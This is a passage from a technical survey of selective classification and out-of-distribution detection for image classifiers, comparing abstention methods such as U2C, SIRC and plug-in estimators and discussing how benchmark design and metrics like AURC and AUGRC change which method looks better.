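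At hospital A, the classifier would then refuse about 50 of every 1,000 ordinary scans, however clear they are. If it is right on 90% of scans and the outlier score is unrelated to its mistakes, those 50 refusals lose 45 right answers and prevent 5 errors. The hospital accepts this loss to protect against unfamiliar scans, but it can't measure that protection with ID data.

### Three outlier scores

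The simplest outlier score is the maximum logit, or largest raw score, with its sign reversed. An input therefore looks unusual if no label gets a high raw score. This requires no extra computation. But a ReLU network's raw scores usually grow far from the training data, so the inputs least like that data can get the lowest outlier scores. An ordinary scan that is hard to read can also have a low maximum logit.

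The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the raw scores. The developer fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new input is from the nearest class centre. Deviations count for more in directions where ID features vary little. The method fails when the network gives new and known classes similar features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

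A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's features to those of the closest stored ID examples. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, but it depends on the same features. Xia and Bouganis (2024) tested one in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, using a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. In separating correctly classified photos from random noise, the score had an AUROC of 99.7%. In separating them from photos of similar new classes, it reached only 68.3%, compared with 85.6% for the MSP. In separating right from wrong answers on ID photos, it reached 68.6%, compared with 90.4% for the MSP.

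### Three objections to the recipe

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz distinguish uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. Their first objection to reject-or-classify is that it treats the two separately. It rejects a very clear pneumonia scan if the outlier score is just above the threshold θ, but classifies a very ambiguous one if the score is just below.

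They also object that abstention is all-or-nothing. If "unfamiliar" is treated as an extra class, the recipe gives it a probability of 0 below θ and 1 above. A single ID scan above θ, or a single nodule scan below it, then makes the cross-entropy infinite.

The third objection is that the two scores are in different units. A distance between features might rise from 10 to 12 while a raw score rises from 2 to 20, so the distance might never outweigh the raw score. This matters when a developer weighs the two scores against each other, but not for reject-or-classify, because changing the units of u changes θ by the same factor and leaves every decision the same.

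### Unified uncertainty calibration

Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), starts with the same calibrated classifier, outlier score and threshold. It then continues as follows:

1. Relabel the 5% of validation inputs above θ as an extra class, "unfamiliar".
2. Fit a function τ that turns the outlier score into a raw score for this class. The fit minimises cross-entropy on the relabelled validation set.
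3. For a new input, apply one softmax to the known labels' raw scores and τ(u).
4. Abstain if "unfamiliar" gets the highest probability.

The table shows four invented scans for a classifier with two labels and θ = 10. The raw score for "normal" is always 0.

| Scan | Raw score for pneumonia | u | τ(u) | Pneumonia | Normal | Unfamiliar | Reject-or-classify | U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
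| 1 | 2.2 | 6 | −2 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | answer | answer |
| 2 | 0.4 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.64 | answer | abstain |
| 3 | 5.0 | 12 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.12 | abstain | answer |
| 4 | 2.2 | 12 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | abstain | abstain |

The methods disagree on scans 2 and 3. U2C rejects scan 2 because it is both ambiguous and somewhat unusual. Scan 3 is more unusual, but U2C still classifies it as pneumonia because the classifier's confidence is so high. If scan 3 comes from hospital A, U2C probably gives a correct answer that reject-or-classify would have withheld. If it shows a nodule, U2C makes an error that reject-or-classify would have avoided. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prove that on new-class inputs, U2C makes fewer errors than reject-or-classify exactly when more of them resemble scan 2 than scan 3. They call the region around scan 3 the "Dunning-Kruger" region, because the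 network has high confidence there despite little training data.

U2C compares τ(u) with the top raw score, which can change even when the classifier's confidence stays the same. If scan 4 had raw scores of 4.2 and 2 instead of 2.2 and 0, the ordinary softmax would still give 0.90 and 0.10. But the probability of "unfamiliar" would fall from 0.67 to 0.21, and U2C would answer.

When u is the maximum logit, both sides of the comparison depend on the same number. As long as τ rises with u, U2C then rejects every input whose maximum logit is below some cutoff, just as reject-or-classify does. U2C can change the cutoff but not the order in which it rejects inputs.

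### Results on ImageNet

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared reject-or-classify with U2C on a standard ImageNet network. They used half of the ImageNet validation photos to set the thresholds and fit τ, and the other half as the ID test set. An error is a wrong label or an abstention on a known class, or any label on a new class. Each cell shows the error rate in per cent, first for reject-or-classify and then for U2C.

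| Test images | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 25.2 → 25.4 | 34.1 → 33.6 | 27.4 → 27.1 |
| Corrupted photos (known classes) | 67.7 → 68.2 | 77.1 → 77.3 | 72.7 → 73.7 |
| Artworks (known classes) | 79.8 → 80.2 | 87.4 → 87.4 | 81.4 → 82.1 |
| SSB-Hard (near-OOD) | 84.8 → 83.1 | 47.2 → 47.2 | 87.1 → 85.1 |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 77.2 → 75.0 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
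| Plants (far-OOD) | 51.8 → 48.3 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |
| Textures (far-OOD) | 52.9 → 50.0 | 28.0 → 24.9 | 10.5 → 9.3 |

U2C reduced errors on almost every new-class collection, by up to 7.4 points. It increased errors mostly on shifted photos of known classes. With the maximum logit, it also slightly increased errors on ordinary ImageNet photos, as expected from a stricter cutoff. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the share of OOD inputs. If the stream mixes ImageNet with NINCO and all errors count equally, the 2.2-point gain on NINCO outweighs the 0.2-point loss on ImageNet only when more than about 8% of the inputs are OOD.

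Calibration followed a similar pattern. With the maximum logit, U2C lowered the ECE from 0.062 to 0.056 on ImageNet and from 0.403 to 0.370 on NINCO. With nearest neighbours, it raised the ECE from 0.550 to 0.566 on corrupted photos and from 0.545 to 0.574 on artworks. An ECE of 0.370 on NINCO is still very poor for a method meant to be calibrated on inputs both in and out of distribution.

The choice of outlier score mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance had less than half the error of the other two scores. Part of this advantage came from refusing far more ID photos than intended. Its ID error was 24.9% on the validation photos used to set the threshold and 34.1% on new ones. The fitted distributions probably matched the validation photos too closely, so new photos from the same source looked unusual.

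The form of τ also mattered, and a curve was safer than a straight line, though not better everywhere. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report a version with a straight line to show that a curve is needed. With nearest neighbours, the straight line raised the error on textures from 10.5% to 26.7%, but it cut the error on plants from 58.5% to 34.9% and the ECE on corrupted photos from 0.550 to 0.398.

### Unusual ID inputs as stand-ins for OOD inputs

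U2C learns about unfamiliar inputs only from the 5% of ID inputs that it relabels. It chooses those inputs by their outlier score, so the new label adds no information beyond u. If τ could take any shape, the best fit would be extremely low below θ and extremely high above it, which is the same as reject-or-classify. U2C differs only because the developer restricts τ to smoother functions. This may be why the flexible curve changed most error rates so little, while the straight line changed some of them a lot.

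Because of this construction, an extra probability of 0.12 for "unfamiliar" means there is roughly a 12% chance that the input belongs among the most unusual 5% of ID inputs. It isn't the chance that the input is OOD, which depends on the source of the OOD inputs and their share of all inputs, and the validation set gives no information about either.

Even a perfect measure of how rare an input is under the ID source would rank inputs in the same order as the density ratio only if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible images. Nodule scans instead lie close to normal scans, where ID inputs are common.

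A better argument for refusing unusual ID inputs is that classifiers often get them wrong. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that predictions on atypical ID inputs are less accurate and more overconfident than on typical ones. But this supports refusing them because they are error-prone, and many still have a correct answer among the known labels. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest that when errors are worse than abstentions, a developer could relabel the classifier's confident mistakes instead. The version of DCM that trains on misclassified ID images uses a similar idea.

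Li, Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against using unusual ID inputs as stand-ins. They used images from ImageNet and a given OOD collection to find the combinations of features that best separated the two. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to those features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so most of the features had been adding noise. However, the combinations that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. Hospital A's most unusual scans might show pacemakers or badly positioned patients, and a developer couldn't learn from either which features change when a nodule appears.

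Even a simple classifier trained directly on the features of ID and OOD images could not separate the harder collections cleanly. In those cases the features lack the necessary information, so no choice of τ can cleanly separate ID from OOD images.

### SIRC

Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) doesn't need stand-ins for OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis proposed it in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* after noticing that a detector's AUROC for separating ID from OOD inputs improves if it scores hard ID inputs as more familiar. But the classifier often gets those inputs wrong, so a selective classifier should refuse them. On their 200-class network, a popular detector called the energy score, log Σ exp(f_k), separated right from wrong ID answers with an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 90.4% for the MSP.

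SIRC therefore keeps the MSP as its main score, S₁, and adds a second score S₂ that should be lower for OOD inputs. The combined confidence is

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

where S₁max is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for the MSP. The classifier abstains when C is below a cutoff. Xia and Bouganis set a three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on ID data, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. If z is the number of standard deviations by which S₂ exceeds its ID average, the formula becomes

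−C = (1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(z + 3)))

For a typical input, with z = 0, the second factor is 1.05 and has almost no effect. At z = −3 it is 2, and at z = −5 it is 8.4. An input with a confidence of 0.99 and z = −5 therefore gets the same C as a typical input with a confidence of 0.92. The second score matters only when it is well outside its usual range. Because the second factor multiplies the classifier's doubt, SIRC never refuses an input when the classifier's confidence is exactly 1.

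The table shows how well several scores separate correctly classified ID inputs from other inputs. The values are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five trained networks. The second score is the residual, which measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mainly vary. ViM is an existing detector that adds the residual to the energy score.

| Score | Wrong ID answers | Similar new classes | Plants | Textures | Colonoscopy | Noise |
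|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 85.6 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 82.8 | 38.1 | 91.3 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 78.9 | 90.1 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 90.4 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 98.2 |

SIRC improved on the MSP for textures and noise, where the residual is informative. It scored only 0.3 points below the MSP on colonoscopy images, whose residuals were more typical than those of the ID photos. ViM gained more where the residual was informative, but it was about 10 points worse than the MSP at identifying wrong answers on ID inputs.

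None of the second scores that Xia and Bouganis tried with SIRC helped much on similar new classes, the case closest to nodule scans. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison also found that adding a second score helped more on far-OOD than on near-OOD inputs. Different second scores worked on different collections, so Xia and Bouganis later extended the method to use several at once. They note that SIRC is not designed to improve the separation of right from wrong ID answers. The plain MSP did best when ID errors dominated the losses.

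### The black-box plug-in estimator

Narasimhan and colleagues instead start from their optimal rule and put existing scores in place of the unknown quantities. Their black-box estimator abstains when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · s_sc(x) − c_out / s_ood(x) < 1 − 2c_in − c_out

Here s_sc is the classifier's confidence, usually the MSP, and s_ood is any score that is higher for familiar inputs. If s_sc is the true probability of the top label and s_ood is the ID density divided by the OOD density, this is the optimal rule with its terms rearranged.

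An ordinary outlier score is not a ratio of densities, and its scale affects when the classifier abstains. With c_in = c_out = 0.1 and a confidence of 0.99, the classifier abstains when 1/s_ood is above 0.92. On such an input, it never abstains if s_ood is in the hundreds and always abstains if s_ood is around 0.01. A developer has to choose the scale and can't determine the right one from ID data.

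Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most four times the sum of two average errors. The first is the error in the estimated label probabilities, and the second is the error in the estimated probability that an input is ID, assuming ID and OOD inputs are equally common. If each averages 0.05, the bound on the extra loss is 0.4, which is too loose to be much use in practice. The second error also can't be measured without OOD data.

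They tested the estimator on ImageNet without any OOD training data, using the same second scores as SIRC, the residual and the feature norm (the sum of the absolute values of the features). Half of the test inputs were OOD. The table gives the area under the same weighted risk–coverage curve as in their mixture tests, and a lower area is better.

| OOD data | MSP | SIRC, norm | Plug-in, norm | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual |
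|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Tissue slides | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Plants | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| Photos chosen to fool a network | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

With the residual, the plug-in estimator did best on five of the eight collections tested. With the feature norm, it did worse than the plain MSP on all eight, while SIRC stayed within 0.012 of the MSP. But on CIFAR-100, the plug-in estimator beat SIRC with both second scores on five of six collections and nearly tied with it on the sixth. With the norm and house numbers as OOD data, the plug-in estimator's area was 0.223, compared with 0.279 for SIRC and 0.307 for the MSP. A score that substitutes well for the density ratio on one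 dataset can therefore hurt performance on another.

### Exact and imperfect scores

When the risk of error and the density ratio are both exact, the best boundary between answering and abstaining is the straight line described earlier. SIRC's boundary is a curve, so it must get some inputs wrong. Suppose the density ratio averages 1 on ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 2. Take one input with a 1% risk of error and a density ratio of 3, and another with a 5% risk and a ratio of 0. A ratio of 3 is only one standard deviation above average, so SIRC's second factor is 1.14 for the first input, compared with 1.03 for the second. Their values of −C are 0.011 and 0.052, and lower is better, so SIRC favors answering the first. Under the formula that Franc and colleagues derived, with α = 0.5 and T_min = 0.9, their scores are 2.71 and 0.05. Lower is better here too, so the second is by far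 the better one to answer.

Franc and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a density ratio learned from labelled OOD images, the closest they could get to the exact ratio. The table gives the area under the curve of their objective in per cent, where lower is better. The default columns use each method's own formula for its settings. The tuned columns use the settings that did best on the test images, which nobody could select this way in practice.

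| OOD data | SIRC, default | Straight line, default | SIRC, tuned | Straight line, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 13.24 | 6.10 | 6.59 | 5.88 |
| NINCO | 10.94 | 8.05 | 6.61 | 6.67 |
| Plants | 6.39 | 4.35 | 4.78 | 4.04 |
| Textures | 10.49 | 4.48 | 7.45 | 4.23 |
| Assorted photos | 8.59 | 7.37 | 6.21 | 5.82 |

The straight line beat SIRC in every comparison when SIRC used its default settings. Tuning SIRC removed most of the gap on SSB-Hard and all of it on NINCO, so much of the gap came from the default settings rather than the shape of SIRC's curve. With those settings, the second score has no effect until it is far outside the ID range, which wastes information if the score is a good density ratio.

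SIRC ignores most of the variation in the second score, which is an advantage when that score is poor. A straight line responds to every change in the score, including the many changes among ordinary ID inputs that are unrelated to being OOD, so it may refuse inputs that the classifier would have got right. SIRC falls back on the MSP for those inputs. When Franc and colleagues used existing outlier scores, the best version of SIRC beat the best straight line by about 0.4 points on each of the two near-OOD collections and did worse on the other three collections.

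SIRC could also outperform the straight line with a learned but cruder density ratio. Franc and colleagues estimated one from a mixture of ID and OOD photos with an ordinary sigmoid, leaving out POSCOD's correction for the ID photos in the mixture. On plants, SIRC then had the smaller area, at 4.34 compared with 5.15 for the straight line. With the corrected estimate, the straight line did better, at 4.16 compared with 8.02 for SIRC. A hospital that has only its own scans can't check how good its second score is on OOD inputs, so SIRC is the safer choice until it has collected some.

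## How the test set-up decides which approach looks better

The nearest-neighbour outlier score that Xia and Bouganis tested was almost perfect at recognising random noise but much worse than the MSP, the classifier's own confidence, at finding wrong answers. Which score looks better therefore depends on which of these results a paper reports. Many of the disagreements between papers on calibration and caution come from what the researchers chose to test.

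### Four kinds of test

Researchers use four main test designs. The first measures calibration error on ID data, which favors classifiers whose confidence matches their accuracy there. The second measures how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs, regardless of whether the classifier's answers are correct. The third measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers on ID data. The fourth mixes ID and OOD inputs and rewards the classifier for accepting only correct answers.

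The nine invented scans below show how much the choice of test set-up matters. Two classifiers give the same answers with different confidences. The cautious classifier's confidence depends more on which hospital a scan comes from than on whether it shows a nodule.

| Scan | Answer | Calibrated classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Hospital A, 2 | right | 0.93 | 0.78 |
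| Hospital A, 3 | right | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Hospital A, 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Hospital A, 5 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Hospital B, 1 | right | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Hospital B, 2 | right | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Nodule, 1 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Nodule, 2 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Because there are so few scans, the calibration error is just the gap between average confidence and accuracy at hospital A. The other rows are AUROCs, so higher is better.

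| Test | Calibrated | Cautious | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error at hospital A | 0.00 | 0.09 | calibrated |
| Hospital A against all other scans | 0.45 | 1.00 | cautious |
| Right against wrong answers at hospital A | 1.00 | 0.50 | calibrated |
| Right against wrong answers on all scans | 0.61 | 0.56 | calibrated |
| The same, but every answer to an OOD scan counts as wrong | 0.65 | 0.90 | cautious |

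The cautious classifier separates hospital A's scans from the others perfectly, but it ranks its one mistake at hospital A above two of its right answers there. A test on hospital A's scans alone reveals that weakness but can't measure how well the classifier separates those scans from others.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports the same drawback in a small test on ID data. A combination of the MSP and entropy separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.924. Adding each image's distance from the centre of its predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The test used one network and one training run, and it included no OOD images, on which the distance might have helped.

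Comparing classifiers by AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, can also mislead when the classifiers give different answers. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors and has an AUROC of 0.80. If it made ten more errors, all with lower confidence than any right answer, its AUROC would rise to about 0.90 while its accuracy fell. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that a test should measure accuracy and confidence ranking together.

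### Choices within a mixed test

A mixed test comes closest to real use, but its result depends on several choices. In the last two rows of the table, the better approach depends on how the test scores the two right answers on hospital B's scans. Kamath and colleagues count right answers on OOD inputs as successes in their question-answering test, while Li and colleagues count every answered OOD input as an error. That rule suits Li and colleagues' collections of new classes, but not a hospital that mostly expects scans from other hospitals.

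The OOD share can also change the result. Suppose hospital B's right answers count as successes and the stream contains four nodule scans instead of two, with the same confidences. The AUROC is then 0.53 for the calibrated classifier and 0.60 for the cautious one, so the cautious one now scores higher. A benchmark's OOD share often reflects the size of the image collections available to its developers, so it may not match the share a hospital receives.

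Replacing the two nodule scans with heart scans would help the cautious classifier even more. If it gave each heart scan a confidence of 0.51 and the calibrated classifier's confidences stayed the same, the cautious classifier's AUROC would be 0.78 and the calibrated classifier's would be 0.61. Researchers also disagree about which inputs are far-OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues call house numbers far-OOD. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) puts them in a middle group, based on distances measured by CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text.

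Computing an AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a hospital has to choose one before it knows which answers are right. A researcher who uses the test labels to pick the best threshold makes any method look better than it would in use. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoided this by fixing its thresholds before applying each one once to untouched test images.

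Gogulapati set thresholds on separate labelled images and accepted one only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate was below 5%. He adjusted the bound to account for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of images he tried. With 1,000 labelled images and a threshold on entropy, the classifier answered 84.8% of the test images, and 2.1% of those answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the combined score that included distance met the 5% requirement. The bound holds only for future inputs from the same source as the labelled images, so it does not cover nodule scans or scans from hospital B.

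### AURC and AUGRC

To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers often average over all of them. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across all levels of coverage. If a test set has N answers, sorted from most to least confident, and R_k is the error rate among the first k, then

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k R_k

A lower AURC is better, and it falls when the classifier makes fewer errors or ranks them lower by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the main measure in 2022 because it reflects both. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors, had a better AUROC than a method that averages the softmax outputs of 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. But training for the averaging method made the classifier more accurate, and that method had the better AURC, 0.067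 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

Two years later, several of the same researchers proposed a replacement. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC puts too much weight on errors made with high confidence. The most confident answer is included in every R_k, and when k is small, a single error makes R_k very large. Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of errors by all N inputs instead of by the k answered ones:

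AUGRC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the first k) / N

In the earlier stream of 1,000 scans, a threshold of 0.80 resulted in 72 errors and a selective risk of 9%. The generalised risk, which is the chance that a scan is answered and the answer is wrong, was 7.2%. AUGRC averages the generalised risk over all thresholds.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers each give ten answers and make two errors.

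| | Positions of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Classifier Y | 3rd and 4th | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

X ranks a right answer above a wrong one in twice as many pairs as Y, but its AURC is worse because its first-ranked answer is wrong, which alone adds 0.29. Moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.10, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.01. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.01. With ten answers and two errors, AUGRC is the number of pairs in which a wrong answer outranks a right one, plus 3, divided by 100. When accuracy is equal, AUGRC therefore always gives the same ranking as AUROC.

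Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on how the classifier will be used. A hospital that plans to classify only the two clearest scans in ten should choose Y, which gets both right, over X, which gets one wrong. AUGRC seems better for comparing methods when nobody knows which threshold a user will choose.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them. The switch matters less when there are few methods to rank. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which compares two ways of abstaining with models trained on images and text, reached the same conclusions with either measure.

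### The benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues

The stated purpose of OOD detection is usually to stop a classifier from making errors, but papers often test only whether a score recognises outliers. Jaeger and colleagues objected to this mismatch and tested whether many scores could separate right answers from wrong ones, on inputs that ranged from ordinary ID photos to new classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier later built their tests on this design, as did Shin and Kim.

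The table compares the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, using vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURCs multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. For the second row, Jaeger and colleagues trained the network on broad categories and left one kind of object out of each.

| Test inputs | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ID) | 14 | 21 |
| Unseen kinds of object (known categories) | 70 | 158 |
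| Corrupted photos (known classes) | 69 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 (new classes) | 238 | 219 |
| Small ImageNet photos (new classes) | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers (new classes) | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance would look like the better choice in a paper that tested only the fourth and fifth rows. But it was worse than the MSP on shifted inputs from known classes, and more than twice as bad on unseen kinds of object. Jaeger and colleagues found that no method consistently beat simple softmax-based scores across all their datasets. Outlier scores did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

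The new-class rows exclude the ID photos that the classifier got wrong. This stops the test from rewarding scores that treat those photos as familiar, the problem that motivated SIRC, but it also means these rows don't measure how well a score handles ID errors and new classes together.

The number format can also change which approach looks better. Storing probabilities as 32-bit numbers rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding reduced the MSP's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 94.9% to 85.9%. A new score could therefore look much better than the MSP only because the MSP was rounded. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit numbers, or temperature scaling before softmax to keep the probabilities away from 1.

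### Two scores, each with its own threshold

Li and colleagues tested the two jobs together in 2026. In their set-up, a classifier answers only if a confidence score and an outlier score both pass their thresholds. They call this double scoring (DS) and measure it in two ways. For DS-F1, they define

- precision = right answers on ID inputs / all answered inputs
- recall = right answers on ID inputs / all ID inputs
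- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. In the earlier stream, the classifier with a single threshold of 0.80 gave 800 answers, of which 665 were correct answers on hospital A's 800 scans. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.83.

DS-AURC measures coverage on ID inputs alone. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each coverage level, then averages these risks over all levels.

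Their opening example compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with ordinary training and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. CutMix gave slightly higher accuracy and separated CIFAR-100 photos from handwritten digits better. But its AURC on ID photos, multiplied by 1,000, was worse, at 69 compared with 62 for ordinary training. Ordinary training also did better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC when the MSP was the confidence score and KL matching was the outlier score. KL matching compares the network's probabilities with the usual pattern for each class.

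We can't tell from this comparison which network is better, because the result depends on the outlier score. In the paper's fuller results, with a nearest-neighbour score and far-OOD images, CutMix had a DS-F1 of 59.8 compared with 58.3 for ordinary training, and a DS-AURC of 312 compared with 335. CutMix's AURC on ID photos also varied between runs by about as much as the gap between the two networks.

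The next table shows how much using a second score alongside the MSP helped. F1 is in per cent and AURC is multiplied by 1,000. The "with second score" columns use whichever second score did best on the test images, so those results are optimistic. DeiT and DINOv3 are vision transformers, and DINOv3 is newer and more accurate.

| Network | OOD images | F1, MSP only | F1, with second score | AURC, MSP only | AURC, with second score |
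|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near | 67.42 | 67.67 | 202 | 196 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 57.03 | 59.16 | 368 | 313 |
| DeiT, ImageNet | near | 70.55 | 70.70 | 241 | 226 |
| DeiT, ImageNet | far | 79.05 | 79.60 | 98 | 77 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | near | 75.42 | 76.82 | 168 | 146 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | far | 84.38 | 85.33 | 48 | 39 |

For the first two networks, adding the second score lowered AURC by 15% and 21% on far-OOD images but by only 3% and 6% on near-OOD ones. With most outlier scores, the near-OOD F1 was almost the same as with the MSP alone, which suggests that the best second threshold rejected almost no inputs. Li and colleagues conclude that current outlier scores help a lot on far-OOD inputs but little on near-OOD ones.

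Their results for DINOv3 fit this conclusion less well. The best second score for that network was ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before measuring how familiar an image is. It lowered near-OOD AURC by 13% and raised near-OOD F1 by 1.4 points, compared with a 0.95-point F1 gain on far-OOD images. A stronger network may have features that distinguish similar classes better, which would give an outlier score more information to use. Li and colleagues also used OOD validation images to choose the settings of their outlier scores, which a hospital with only its own scans couldn't do.

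On near-OOD images, better training helped more than adding a second score. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, blends training images with one another and with textures, averages the network's weights over time, and favours weights that can change slightly without much effect. On CIFAR-100, SURE+ reduced near-OOD AURC from 202 to 173 with the MSP alone, while ordinary training with the best second score reached 196. Part of SURE+'s improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. On far-OOD images, SURE+ with the MSP alone reached 314, about the same as ordinary training with the best second score.

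### Why double scoring cannot lose on test data

Li and colleagues prove that double scoring never does worse than a single score on their measures. The possible pairs of thresholds include those where the outlier threshold lets every input through, leaving only the confidence score, so the best pair is at least as good as the best single threshold.

The proof assumes that the researcher chooses thresholds using the test labels, and it would still hold if the second score were random numbers. On a finite test set, some threshold on those numbers would probably refuse slightly more wrong answers than right ones by chance, which would raise DS-F1. A higher DS-F1 is therefore weak evidence that a second score contains useful information, especially when the gain is a fraction of a point.

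For the MSP and ViM on near-OOD images, the reported DS-F1 is 67.46 with the MSP as the confidence score and ViM as the outlier score, but 47.25 with the roles reversed. Swapping the roles should make no difference, since an input must pass both thresholds, so the software apparently doesn't treat the two scores as the definition requires. This also suggests caution about small differences in the reported results.

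A fairer check is to choose thresholds on one set of data and test them on another. Li and colleagues did this once, with MSP and ReAct. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation photos mixed with CIFAR-10 photos, then tested them on CIFAR-100 test photos mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Scores used | Thresholds from validation data | Thresholds tuned on test data |
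|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Double scoring still did best when thresholds were chosen on validation data, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from tuning on the test data. But it beat the MSP by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.7 when all thresholds were tuned on the test data. Double scoring did 5.9 points worse with validation thresholds than with test-tuned ones, a loss several times its gain from the second score.

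The thresholds transferred badly because the OOD inputs had changed. CIFAR-10 photos resemble CIFAR-100 photos, and the best pair of thresholds for that mixture required an MSP of at least 0.927. For the digits, the best MSP threshold was 0.371. ReAct could probably reject many digits by itself, so the strict MSP threshold mostly discarded correct answers. A hospital that tuned its thresholds on last year's unfamiliar scans could have the same problem.

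The low F1 values also show how unusual this mixture was. A classifier with 77% accuracy that answered everything would have an F1 of 52% if ID and OOD inputs were equally common. The best F1 with the MSP was only 27.2%, so the mixture must have contained more than three digit images for every CIFAR-100 photo. The experiment used only one pair of mixtures, and variation between runs was not reported, so it is stronger evidence that thresholds transfer badly than that double scoring gains 1.1 points over the better single score.

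### Different winners for different shifts

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a much wider range of scores, using both AURC and AUGRC. They trained a convolutional network, an older kind of image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned a broadly pretrained vision transformer. They used four sets of ID classes and divided the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups. They ranked the methods on each test rather than averaging AURCs, which differ greatly in size between datasets, and looked for groups of methods whose ranks did not differ significantly.

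| Test | Leading scores, convolutional network | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ID data | softmax probabilities | softmax probabilities |
| Near-OOD | raw scores, nearest neighbours | gradients, feature reconstruction |
| Middle and far-OOD | nearest neighbours, class centres, distance to decision boundary | gradients, feature reconstruction |

Gradient scores measure how strongly an input would change the network's weights, and reconstruction scores measure how poorly the usual patterns in ID features describe an input. Simple functions of the softmax probabilities, rather than either of these kinds of score, were best at finding ID errors with both networks.

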